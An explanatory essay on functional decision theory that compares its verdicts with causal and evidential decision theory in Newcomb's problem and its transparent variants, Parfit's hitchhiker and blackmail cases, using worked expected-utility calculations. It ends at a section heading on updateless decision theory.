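# Functional decision theory: its verdicts when predictions are visible, and its extension to sequential decisions

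## What do functional, causal and evidential decision theory tell an agent to do?

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and to choose the output that leads to the best expected outcome, counting every place where something runs or predicts that function. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as an alternative to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which philosophers had debated for about forty years. CDT tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. EDT tells it to choose the act that is the best news, given what it has observed.

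All three theories evaluate options by expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good the agent finds it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that option. A lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of $50 has an expected utility of $5, if dollars stand for utility, as they will from here on. The theories disagree about how to determine these probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the causal view considers only how they depend causally on the option, not the evidence the option provides about the outcome. EDT also counts that evidence, and FDT uses a third method.

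Functional, causal and evidential decision theory agree on most choices, but they can disagree when a predictor is involved. A predictor is anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast, such as a shrewd negotiator or a program that has a copy of the agent's source code. It may forecast a single action, such as taking an umbrella, or a whole policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it."

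### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. This is the opaque form of the problem; in the transparent form, the agent can also see into box B.

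| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more in either column, and nothing the agent does now can change which column it is in. The case for one-boxing is that people who one-box almost always end up in the top left cell, while people who two-box almost always end up in the bottom right. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate among philosophers without a consensus. Neal favors two-boxing against any predictor that someone could build with present technology. But Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and an agent who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

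### The three rules

Yudkowsky and Soares start from a formula that all sides can accept:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of each, and x is what the agent has observed. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that outcome oⱼ comes about in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after observing x. The hooked arrow is the blank that each theory fills in its own way:

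EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Fₓ = a))

"Argmaxₐ" picks out the act a that maximizes the expression after it. E is the expected value under P, the agent's probabilities, and V is the utility of the outcome. OBS and ACT are variables for what the agent observes and what it physically does, and the upright bar means "given". G is a graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Fₓ is shorthand for a variable that Yudkowsky and Soares write out in full, with underlining. It stands for the output of the FDT function when run on the agent's own model and on observation x. The model therefore contains a variable for the result of consulting the model, but this self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a name for the output before knowing its value,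 just as one can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum.

The term "do" marks an intervention, which means setting a variable in a model to a value and recomputing only what depends on it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) explains that CDT cuts the node for the action off from its causes and sets its value directly, leaving everything upstream unchanged. Conditioning on an act instead means treating it as something one has learned and revising every belief it bears on, including beliefs about its causes.

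In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, someone must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we condition on her taking the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if we intervene in the model to make her take the $1, she is $99 worse off.

EDT conditions on the act, CDT intervenes on the act, and FDT intervenes on the output of the function that produces the act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) sums up FDT's approach as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." CDT's graph has only causal arrows, so FDT needs a graph that also has arrows from a computation to everything in the world that carries it out or models it. Yudkowsky and Soares take FDT's graph as given and admit that nobody yet has a general method for drawing it.

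### The sums for Newcomb's problem

An EDT agent asks what it should expect on learning that it had one-boxed. Box B would then be full with probability 0.99, which gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. On learning that it had two-boxed, it should expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. It takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the first figure as $999,000 when they discuss EDT, a slip; their passage on FDT has it right.)

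The predictor need not be very accurate for EDT to recommend one-boxing. If she is right with probability R, EDT recommends it whenever R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, which Neal calculates is any R above 0.5005. But EDT has an odd weakness here, because it can't condition on an event of probability zero and so ignores any act that the agent is certain it won't perform. An EDT agent that is already certain it will two-box therefore two-boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

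A CDT agent starts with some probability p that box B is full. Intervening on the act doesn't change p, because the graph has no arrow from the act to the box. One-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

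An FDT agent considers the two possible outputs of its own decision function. If the function outputs "one-box", the agent takes only box B, which the predictor, having modelled that function, filled with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If the function outputs "two-box", box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but the FDT agent reaches them by intervening on its function's output rather than by treating its act as evidence. It assumes that an accurate model of its function gives the same output as the function itself, which doesn't require a signal to travel back in time to the predictor.

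An FDT agent who knows all this will be nearly sure that box B is full, but it still won't take both boxes. To work out what would happen if it two-boxed, it has to imagine its function giving the other output, and in that scenario box B is probably empty. That is worse than the scenario in which it takes only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares give this reply to the objection that the agent can safely take both boxes once it is nearly sure that box B is full. They say the objection confuses what the agent believes with what it imagines would happen if it two-boxed.

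Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the dominance argument, which says that two-boxing is better whichever column of the table the agent is in. That argument varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, and CDT and FDT disagree about whether one may do that. If the link between prediction and choice is held fixed instead, switching to two boxes makes the agent worse off. I think they are right that the dominance argument is not neutral between the theories. But this does not show that FDT is right to hold the link fixed. A causal decision theorist can still say that the contents of the box are already settled, that the agent knows it, and that the predictor has merely arranged to reward people who choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this last charge that the predictor responds only to the choice she foresees, however the agent arrives at it.

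### Two calculators and a lesion

FDT needs a principle for what changes with the function's output and what stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares use subjunctive dependence, the relation between two things that both depend on the output of the same function. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are each given 6288 + 1048. Both show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but they match because both calculators compute the same function. Someone who reads one display can therefore be fairly sure of the other, though not certain, since a calculator can break down. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is like a calculator with an occasional fault, which weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it.

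Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's output would have written something different if the output had been different. A coincidental match does not count as dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

An agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin is in the same position as the calculators. The two are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The CDT agent defects because its act has no effect on the twin, and the twin does the same. The FDT agent reasons that it and its twin compute the same function, so they will either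 both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. It therefore cooperates.

An EDT agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but EDT and FDT disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem's imaginary world, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. The fatal cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains from smoking, because its calculation uses the same probabilities as in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent smokes, because the act has no influence on the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so the chance of cancer is the same whichever choice the agent's decision function outputs, and smoking adds $1,000. FDT thus recommends both one-boxing and smoking, a combination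 that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 no rational agent could consistently choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking lesion example "badly confused" and keep it for its history. If the lesion works by making people love smoking, an agent who notices its own craving gets no further evidence about the lesion from choosing to smoke, so an EDT agent can smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Blocking it requires assuming that the agent does not know its own desires.

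Soares and Levinstein therefore prefer a case they call XOR Blackmail, in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether it does, and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. Suppose the predictor is infallible and the probability of termites before any letter came was t. An agent whose function outputs "pay" expects to lose t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, while one whose function outputs "refuse" expects to lose only t × $1,000,000. Paying changes when the letter comes but not whether there are termites, so the FDT agent refuses, as does the CDT agent.

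A predictor differs from a lesion in that it would have behaved differently if the agent's decision procedure had produced a different output. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, quantifies this difference. Sjölander models the smoking lesion as confounding, where two things are correlated because they share a cause. The model of Newcomb's problem differs chiefly by an extra arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. Suppose someone could assign a decision theory to a whole population, and let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when people follow CDT instead of EDT. If the agents have accurate beliefs and the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to one-box, CDT earns more only when Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With Nozick's prizes that ratio is 0.001, so Δ would have to be below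 a tenth of a percentage point.

This measures how well a theory does as a rule for a population, and a causal decision theorist can fairly reply that the agent in front of the boxes faces a different question. But it does draw attention to how the predictor works, which the phrase "99% accurate" leaves out. A predictor could score well by sorting people into categories, such as graduate students in philosophy, without modelling how any of them thinks; the predictors that Neal considers feasible today work roughly like this. Changing one agent's decision would not change such a forecast. By FDT's test, that predictor looks more like a lesion than a second calculator, so an FDT agent should arguably take both boxes. The distinction makes no difference to EDT's advice, provided that the agent regards itself as typical of its category.

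### What the agent does with an observation

So far the agents have chosen between boxes without seeing anything that told them what the predictor had done. When they do see something, CDT and FDT differ in a second way, which is already present in their formulas. CDT's formula conditions on "OBS = x", so the agent updates its probabilities on what it sees and then compares acts in the world as it now believes it to be. In FDT's formula, the observation appears only as the subscript on Fₓ. If the FDT agent sees y instead of x, it considers the variable Fᵧ instead of Fₓ, and asks what would follow if its function gave each possible output on input y. It does not first rule out the scenarios in which it would have seen something else.

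An FDT agent can respond to evidence, since its function can give one output on x and another on y. But it does not treat the observation as fixed while it weighs its options. If a different output would have led a predictor to show it something different, the agent takes that into account. This matters a great deal when box B is transparent, but changes nothing in the opaque problem.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two differences between FDT and CDT. They add to the causal graph a node for the agent's decision rule, which determines how it responds to what it observes. This allows a hybrid theory that intervenes on the rule and ignores observations, as FDT does, but counts only physical causes, as CDT does. The hybrid one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the agent's rule already existed for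 the predictor to study, and so is a cause of her forecast. It defects against the twin because the agent's rule does not physically cause the twin's, and cooperating would require it to count logical dependence as well.

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a theory on which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule that assigns an output to every observation. Under the formula above, the agent chooses one output for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the policy version, and that as far as they can tell the two versions give different verdicts only in some problems with several agents.

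Most of these ideas predate 2017. David Gauthier argued in the 1990s for judging whole courses of action instead of single acts, Gary Drescher discussed the transparent boxes in 2006, and Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists ought to one-box. Functional decision theory developed most directly from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 and the updateless decision theory that Dai (2009) sketched in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In Dai's theory, the agent is an algorithm that receives a string of memories and sense data and must choose a string to output.

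### When the three theories agree

In a one-shot problem, all three rules give the same answer if every correlation between the agent's act and the rest of the world exists because the act causes it. (The link between the act and the agent's own decision function is exempt.) With no observation to consider, and F for the function's output, Yudkowsky and Soares write the condition's consequence as a chain of equalities:

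E(V | a) = E(V | do(a)) = E(V | do(F = a))

Functional, causal and evidential decision theory normally agree about whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one keeps the agent dry but isn't evidence of anything else she cares about, and nothing she cares about depends on a prediction of her choice. Conditioning on the act (evidential), intervening on the act (causal) and intervening on the function (functional) therefore all describe the same scenario.

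The condition is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. If Newcomb's predictor were right only 50.01% of the time, the forecast would still correlate with the choice without being caused by it. But the correlation would be too weak to outweigh the sure $1,000, so followers of all three theories would take both boxes.

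## What does functional decision theory recommend when the agent can see the prediction?

In the transparent Newcomb problem, FDT recommends taking only box B, even when the agent can see $1,000,000 in it and $1,000 in the other box. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. The problem, from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

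### What the predictor forecasts

The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw that both boxes were full, rather than what it will actually do. She might do this by running a model of the agent on the input "both boxes are full". If the model outputs "two-box", she leaves box B empty, so the agent never sees two full boxes.

A simpler rule would be to fill box B for anyone who is going to one-box. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on an online reference site, notes that no predictor could follow this rule with every possible agent. An agent who would one-box on seeing an empty box and two-box on seeing a full one would falsify any forecast the predictor made. The reverse kind of agent, who one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one, causes a milder problem because either forecast would come true, so the rule doesn't settle what the predictor puts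 in the box.

MacDermott and colleagues trace the trouble to a loop. The act depends on what the agent sees, which depends on the prediction, which under the simple rule depends on the act. They avoid this by letting a prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning its whole pattern of responses, but never on the act itself. Drescher's condition meets this requirement, since "what it would do on seeing both boxes full" is one of those responses. They mention that another author avoided the loop by banning agents from following the awkward policies.

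Drescher's condition makes the predictor's accuracy harder to check. An onlooker can compare the forecast with the agent's choice only when box B is full, because when it is empty nobody finds out what the agent would have done with a full one. In Arbital's version, everyone who has seen a full box has one-boxed, and some of those who saw an empty one were indignant. The calculations below assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time about agents of either kind. She must be fallible, because otherwise an agent who saw a full box and considered two-boxing would be considering something impossible.

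### Why CDT and EDT take both boxes

A CDT agent who sees that box B is full first updates on this, so its probability that the box is full goes to 1. It then intervenes on its act to compare the payoffs. Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it two-boxes.

An EDT agent gets the same two figures. When box B is opaque, EDT one-boxes because doing so is evidence that the box is full. When the box is transparent, the agent already knows its contents, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them. If it sees a full box and supposes that it two-boxes, it concludes that the predictor made a mistake, not that the box is empty. EDT therefore two-boxes in the transparent problem.

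The predictor can follow this reasoning, so agents of both kinds usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000. On average they get $11,000. An EDT agent expects $990,000 from the opaque problem, so seeing into the box costs it $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would pay to be blindfolded.

These verdicts assume that the agent knows it is real and not a simulation. Neal's argument about simulations in the opaque problem also applies here, provided that the agent cares about what its real counterpart wins. CDT then recommends one-boxing if the agent has more than about a one in a thousand chance of being the simulation, because a thousandth of $1,000,000 is the $1,000 in box A.

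### Why FDT takes one

Let F(full) and F(empty) be the outputs of the FDT agent's decision function on seeing a full and an empty box B. An agent who sees a full box intervenes on F(full). The predictor's forecast depends on this output, and so does the agent's act, but only if the box is in fact full. If it is empty, F(empty) controls the act instead. Yudkowsky and Soares write q for the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box, which gives:

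F(full) = one-box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

F(full) = two-box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(They misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) The first line is larger by at least $979,010 whatever q is, so the agent takes one box.

In the second line, the agent imagines a scenario in which it would probably see an empty box, even though it knows that box B is full. The predictor modelled the same computation that the agent is now running. If that computation had ended in "two-box", the predictor would probably have left box B empty, and the agent would be running the computation for an empty box instead.

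The right choice on seeing an empty box is much less controversial. The predictor never asked about F(empty), so F(empty) has no influence on what she put in the box. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing, so FDT, CDT and EDT all two-box, and the correct value of q is 1.

With two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies:

| Policy | If the predictor is right (99%) | If she is wrong (1%) | Average |
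|---|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

FDT follows the policy in the first row, and CDT and EDT follow the one in the third. Topper (2020) observes in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that an FDT agent does slightly better here than in the opaque problem, because if the predictor misjudges it, it can see that box B is empty and take the $1,000 instead of leaving with nothing. At 99% accuracy, this adds $10 to its average payoff.

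The predictor can be far less accurate than this. If she is right with probability R, the first policy beats always two-boxing when

R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000 > (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

This simplifies to R × $1,999,000 > $1,000,000, so R must exceed about 50.025%. That is slightly lower than the 50.05% threshold for EDT in the opaque problem, because the misjudged one-boxer now gets the $1,000. For a large prize H and a small prize L, the general threshold is H / (2H − L), which rises towards 100% as L approaches H. If the small prize were half the large one, FDT would two-box against any predictor who was right less than two-thirds of the time.

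Topper also ran an evolutionary simulation of the problem. In each generation, 3,000 agents, initially half FDT and half CDT, played 100 rounds for prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 against a predictor with 99% accuracy. Agents who earned more were more likely to reproduce. FDT spread so fast that the population after 200 generations was the same even when it started with only CDT agents. Topper then drew the prizes and an accuracy between 50% and 100% at random, and FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. When the accuracy is below the threshold, FDT also two-boxes, so the two theories earn the same. But the simulation calculates each type of agent's earnings from the formulas above, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test it independently. A causal decision theorist can accept all these figures and still deny that they show how an agent should choose when it sees a full box.

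### Which part of FDT produces the verdict

MacDermott and colleagues attribute FDT's verdict in the transparent problem to how it treats observations rather than to what it counts as dependence. They call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates the agent's decision rule without conditioning on what the agent has seen. Updateless EDT and updateless CDT, their hybrid theory that counts only physical causes, both recommend one-boxing when the agent sees a full box. A version of FDT that keeps logical dependence but conditions on the observation recommends taking both boxes.

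According to Arbital, however, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, uses logical dependence and updates on seeing the full box but still one-boxes. The two accounts differ in the order of the steps. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues define, the agent first supposes that it two-boxes and then considers only scenarios in which box B is full, so the million is safe. In Arbital's version, the agent first updates on the full box. It then supposes that its algorithm outputs "two-box" and recomputes everything that depends on that output, including the contents of the box it is looking at. Updating on the full box therefore leads to two-boxing only if the agent also holds the box's contents fixed in every scenario it imagines.

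### If the predictor asks about an empty box

The phrase "FDT one-boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem" is shorthand for a verdict that depends on the predictor's question. Suppose that she fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing box B *empty*. To qualify for the million, an agent must now be disposed to walk away from a visible $1,000 with nothing at all. The four policies then pay as follows:

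| Policy | If the predictor is right (99%) | If she is wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | $990,990 |
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |

The best and worst policies are the reverse of those under Drescher's rule. An FDT agent who sees a full box takes both, since F(full) affects only how much it collects. If it sees an empty box, it leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. As before, the predictor needs an accuracy of only about 50.03% for this policy to be the best. Under either rule, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they average $11,000.

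FDT thus tells the agent to give up $1,000 in the situation the predictor asked about and to take both boxes in the other. How often the agent gives up the money depends on the rule. Under Drescher's rule, the FDT agent sees a full box 99% of the time, and each time it leaves the $1,000 and takes the million. Under the empty-box rule, it sees an empty box only when the predictor has misjudged it, which happens 1% of the time. It then gives up the $1,000 for nothing in return, knowing that it is in the unlucky 1%. Anyone who finds one-boxing at a full box merely eccentric may well find one-boxing at an empty box harder to accept, but FDT reaches both verdicts by the same calculation.

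The predictor must also foresee anything the agent makes its choice depend on. Arbital describes a trick, credited to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, for an agent who has until the end of the day to choose. On seeing a full box, the agent resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index rises that day. If the predictor foresaw this resolution, she filled the box only because she expected the index to rise, so the agent can buy call options in the morning. The profit could easily exceed a million dollars. The trick works only if she can forecast both the agent and the market. A predictor who knows only how the agent tends to think would lose her accuracy as soon as the agent tied its choice to something she couldn't foresee.

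### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a better-known problem with almost the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a lift to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and give it to her. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once it is in the city.

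CDT and EDT say no. The agent is already in the city, so paying gains it nothing and learning that it had paid would only be bad news. An agent who can foresee this can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves it behind. An FDT agent compares the two outputs its decision function could give in the city:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

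Functional decision theory recommends paying the driver, even if the driver's predictions are less accurate. In Topper's example, the driver predicts with 70% accuracy, so an agent who would pay expects to lose $300,700, while one who would refuse expects to lose $700,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem. The payoffs bear this out:

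| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the city, pays | −$1,000 | Full box, one-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| In the city, refuses | $0 | Full box, two-boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Empty box, two-boxes | $1,000 |

Each payoff on the right is $1,001,000 higher than its counterpart on the left. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't affect which option any of the three theories prefers, so the break-even accuracy is again 50.03%. The match covers only two of the four policies, because an agent left in the desert has no choice to make, and so nothing there corresponds to one-boxing at an empty box. No theory recommends one-boxing at an empty box under Drescher's rule, so the difference doesn't affect the verdicts.

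The driver detects lies, so she reads whether the agent *believes* it will pay. An agent who sincerely but wrongly believed this would get the lift and could then keep its money. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the agents are clever enough to know what they would do in the city. The driver's reading then depends on the decision function through the agent's knowledge of itself. If she went by something else, such as whether the agent had an honest face, her decision would not depend on the function, and an FDT agent who knew this would refuse to pay.

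Many people think that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this difference comes from how the problems are described, since death in the desert is a vivid image and refusing to pay betrays someone who saved the agent's life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. However, the betrayal may itself be a reason to pay. Someone who would give more than $1,000 to avoid breaking a promise to her rescuer has a good causal reason to pay the driver, but no similar reason to leave a box behind. The problems are equivalent only if the agent cares about nothing except the money and its life, and people who say they would pay may be imagining someone who cares about more than that.

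### Mechanical blackmail

FDT can also recommend refusing to pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Mechanical Blackmail problem, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter, which the agent has now received.

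CDT and EDT agents pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she can safely target them. An FDT agent compares the possible outputs of its decision function on receiving the letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", a perfect predictor never starts the program and the agent loses nothing, so the FDT agent refuses.

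This verdict is much more sensitive to error than the verdict on the boxes. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly takes a refuser for a payer. An agent who would pay is always blackmailed, on Yudkowsky and Soares's assumption, and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is therefore better only if

e × $1,000,000 < $1,000

which means that e must be below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an error rate of 0.09%, at which a refuser loses $900 on average and FDT refuses. They go on to say that the agent would pay at a rate of 0.011%, but this is a slip. A refuser would lose only $110 on average at that rate, so FDT would refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, where the average loss is $1,100.

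FDT therefore does not always recommend refusing blackmail. If the blackmailer misjudged refusers 1% of the time, the error rate of the predictor in Newcomb's problem, refusing would cost $10,000 on average and paying would cost $1,000, so an FDT agent would pay. It would also pay a blackmailer who started the program without making any prediction. Refusing blackmail risks a million dollars to save $1,000, so even a slight risk rules it out. One-boxing instead gives up $1,000 for a better chance of a million, which is worthwhile even if the chance improves only slightly.

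The ratio of the demand to the damage sets the threshold, which need not be so strict. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the original version from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the agent is an artificial stock trader. A researcher demands $100 million to deactivate a virus that would otherwise cost the trader at least $150 million. If the loss would be exactly $150 million, the trader should refuse as long as the researcher mistakenly targets fewer than two-thirds of the traders who would refuse.

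An FDT agent facing a blackmailer with an error rate of 0.09% will occasionally receive the letter anyway. It will know that she has misjudged it, but it will still refuse to pay and lose the million. Like the agent that sees the empty box, it follows the best policy even when doing so guarantees a loss. Critics of FDT find this the hardest part to accept.

### XOR Blackmail

In XOR Blackmail, EDT is the only one of the three theories that recommends paying. The termite letter goes only to agents who would pay and have no termites, or who would refuse and have termites. Once the letter arrives, paying is therefore evidence that the agent has no termites, although it doesn't affect whether there are any.

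The size of the mistake is clearer in the original version, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls Evidential Blackmail. An artificial trader believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the trader perfectly, sends a letter on the same terms as the termite letter and asks for $100 million. A trader that would refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, so its average loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000. One that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. It pays $99.6 million on average and still loses the same $600,000 to scandals, since paying doesn't make them less likely, for a total average loss of $100.2 million.

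CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares show that they imagine different consequences of paying. Suppose that there are termites, the letter has come and each agent has refused. The CDT agent thinks that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. That would mean that a predictor it knows to be infallible had made an error. The FDT agent thinks that if it had paid, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter, but the termites would still have been there.

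In XOR Blackmail, FDT refuses to pay however accurate the predictor is. The prediction determines only whether the letter comes, so a policy of paying can never reduce the damage, and it costs $1,000 every time the letter arrives. In Mechanical Blackmail, accuracy matters because the prediction determines whether the harm happens. The agent therefore has to weigh the money it saves by refusing against the risk that the predictor makes a mistake.

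An EDT agent pays even if it already expects to pay, and according to Yudkowsky and Soares it refuses only if it gives paying a probability of zero. A version of EDT that chose its policy before the letter came would also refuse, as the averages above show. But an agent doesn't have to ignore the letter to refuse. MacDermott and colleagues note that the version of FDT that conditions on what it has seen disagrees with EDT in this problem. XOR Blackmail thus tests whether a theory recognizes that the agent's choice affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites.

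David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, and relied on Newcomb's problem to show it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong case, since theories such as FDT also recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. XOR Blackmail is a better test of Lewis's charge because FDT and CDT both give a different verdict from EDT.

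### The verdicts by theory

FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT in four rows of the table below. In each, the FDT agent accepts a loss it could avoid by acting differently now, because a policy of accepting that loss does better on average. The rows for Newcomb's problem, its transparent versions and the hitchhiker assume a predictor with 99% accuracy. All the EDT verdicts assume an agent that hasn't ruled out either option in advance, and the smoking lesion row also assumes that the EDT agent doesn't know its own desires.

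| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Transparent Newcomb, agent sees a full box | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Transparent Newcomb, agent sees an empty box | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box |
| Empty-box rule, agent sees a full box | Two-box | Two-box | Two-box |
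| Empty-box rule, agent sees an empty box | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Mechanical Blackmail, error rate below 0.1% | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Mechanical Blackmail, error rate above 0.1% | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

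## When does choosing a policy differ from choosing an action?

Choosing a policy differs from choosing an action when the best response to one observation depends on how the agent would respond to another. The FDT formula used so far chooses an action, while the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer chooses a whole policy:

Action version: choose argmaxₐ E(V | do(Fₓ = a))

Policy version: find π* = argmax_π E(V | do(F = π)), then take the action π*(x)

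Here π is a policy, and F without a subscript stands for the decision procedure's output before any observation. The action version sets only the response to observation x and uses the agent's beliefs about itself to predict its responses to other observations. The policy version sets the responses to all observations at once, then looks up the response to x.

Both versions differ from the action-level reasoning of CDT and EDT, which compare the actions open now, given what the agent has seen.

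In the transparent Newcomb problem, the policy version picks the best of the four policies, which is to one-box if box B is full and two-box if it is empty. The action version reaches the same policy in two separate steps. When the box is full, one-boxing is better whatever the agent would do if it were empty. When the box is empty, two-boxing raises the agent's average payoff by $10 if it would one-box at a full box and by $990 if it wouldn't. Neither answer depends on the other, so the agent loses nothing by working them out separately. The action version also has less to compute, since with two actions and twenty possible observations it compares two actions rather than 1,048,576 policies.

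### Updateless decision theory and its bug

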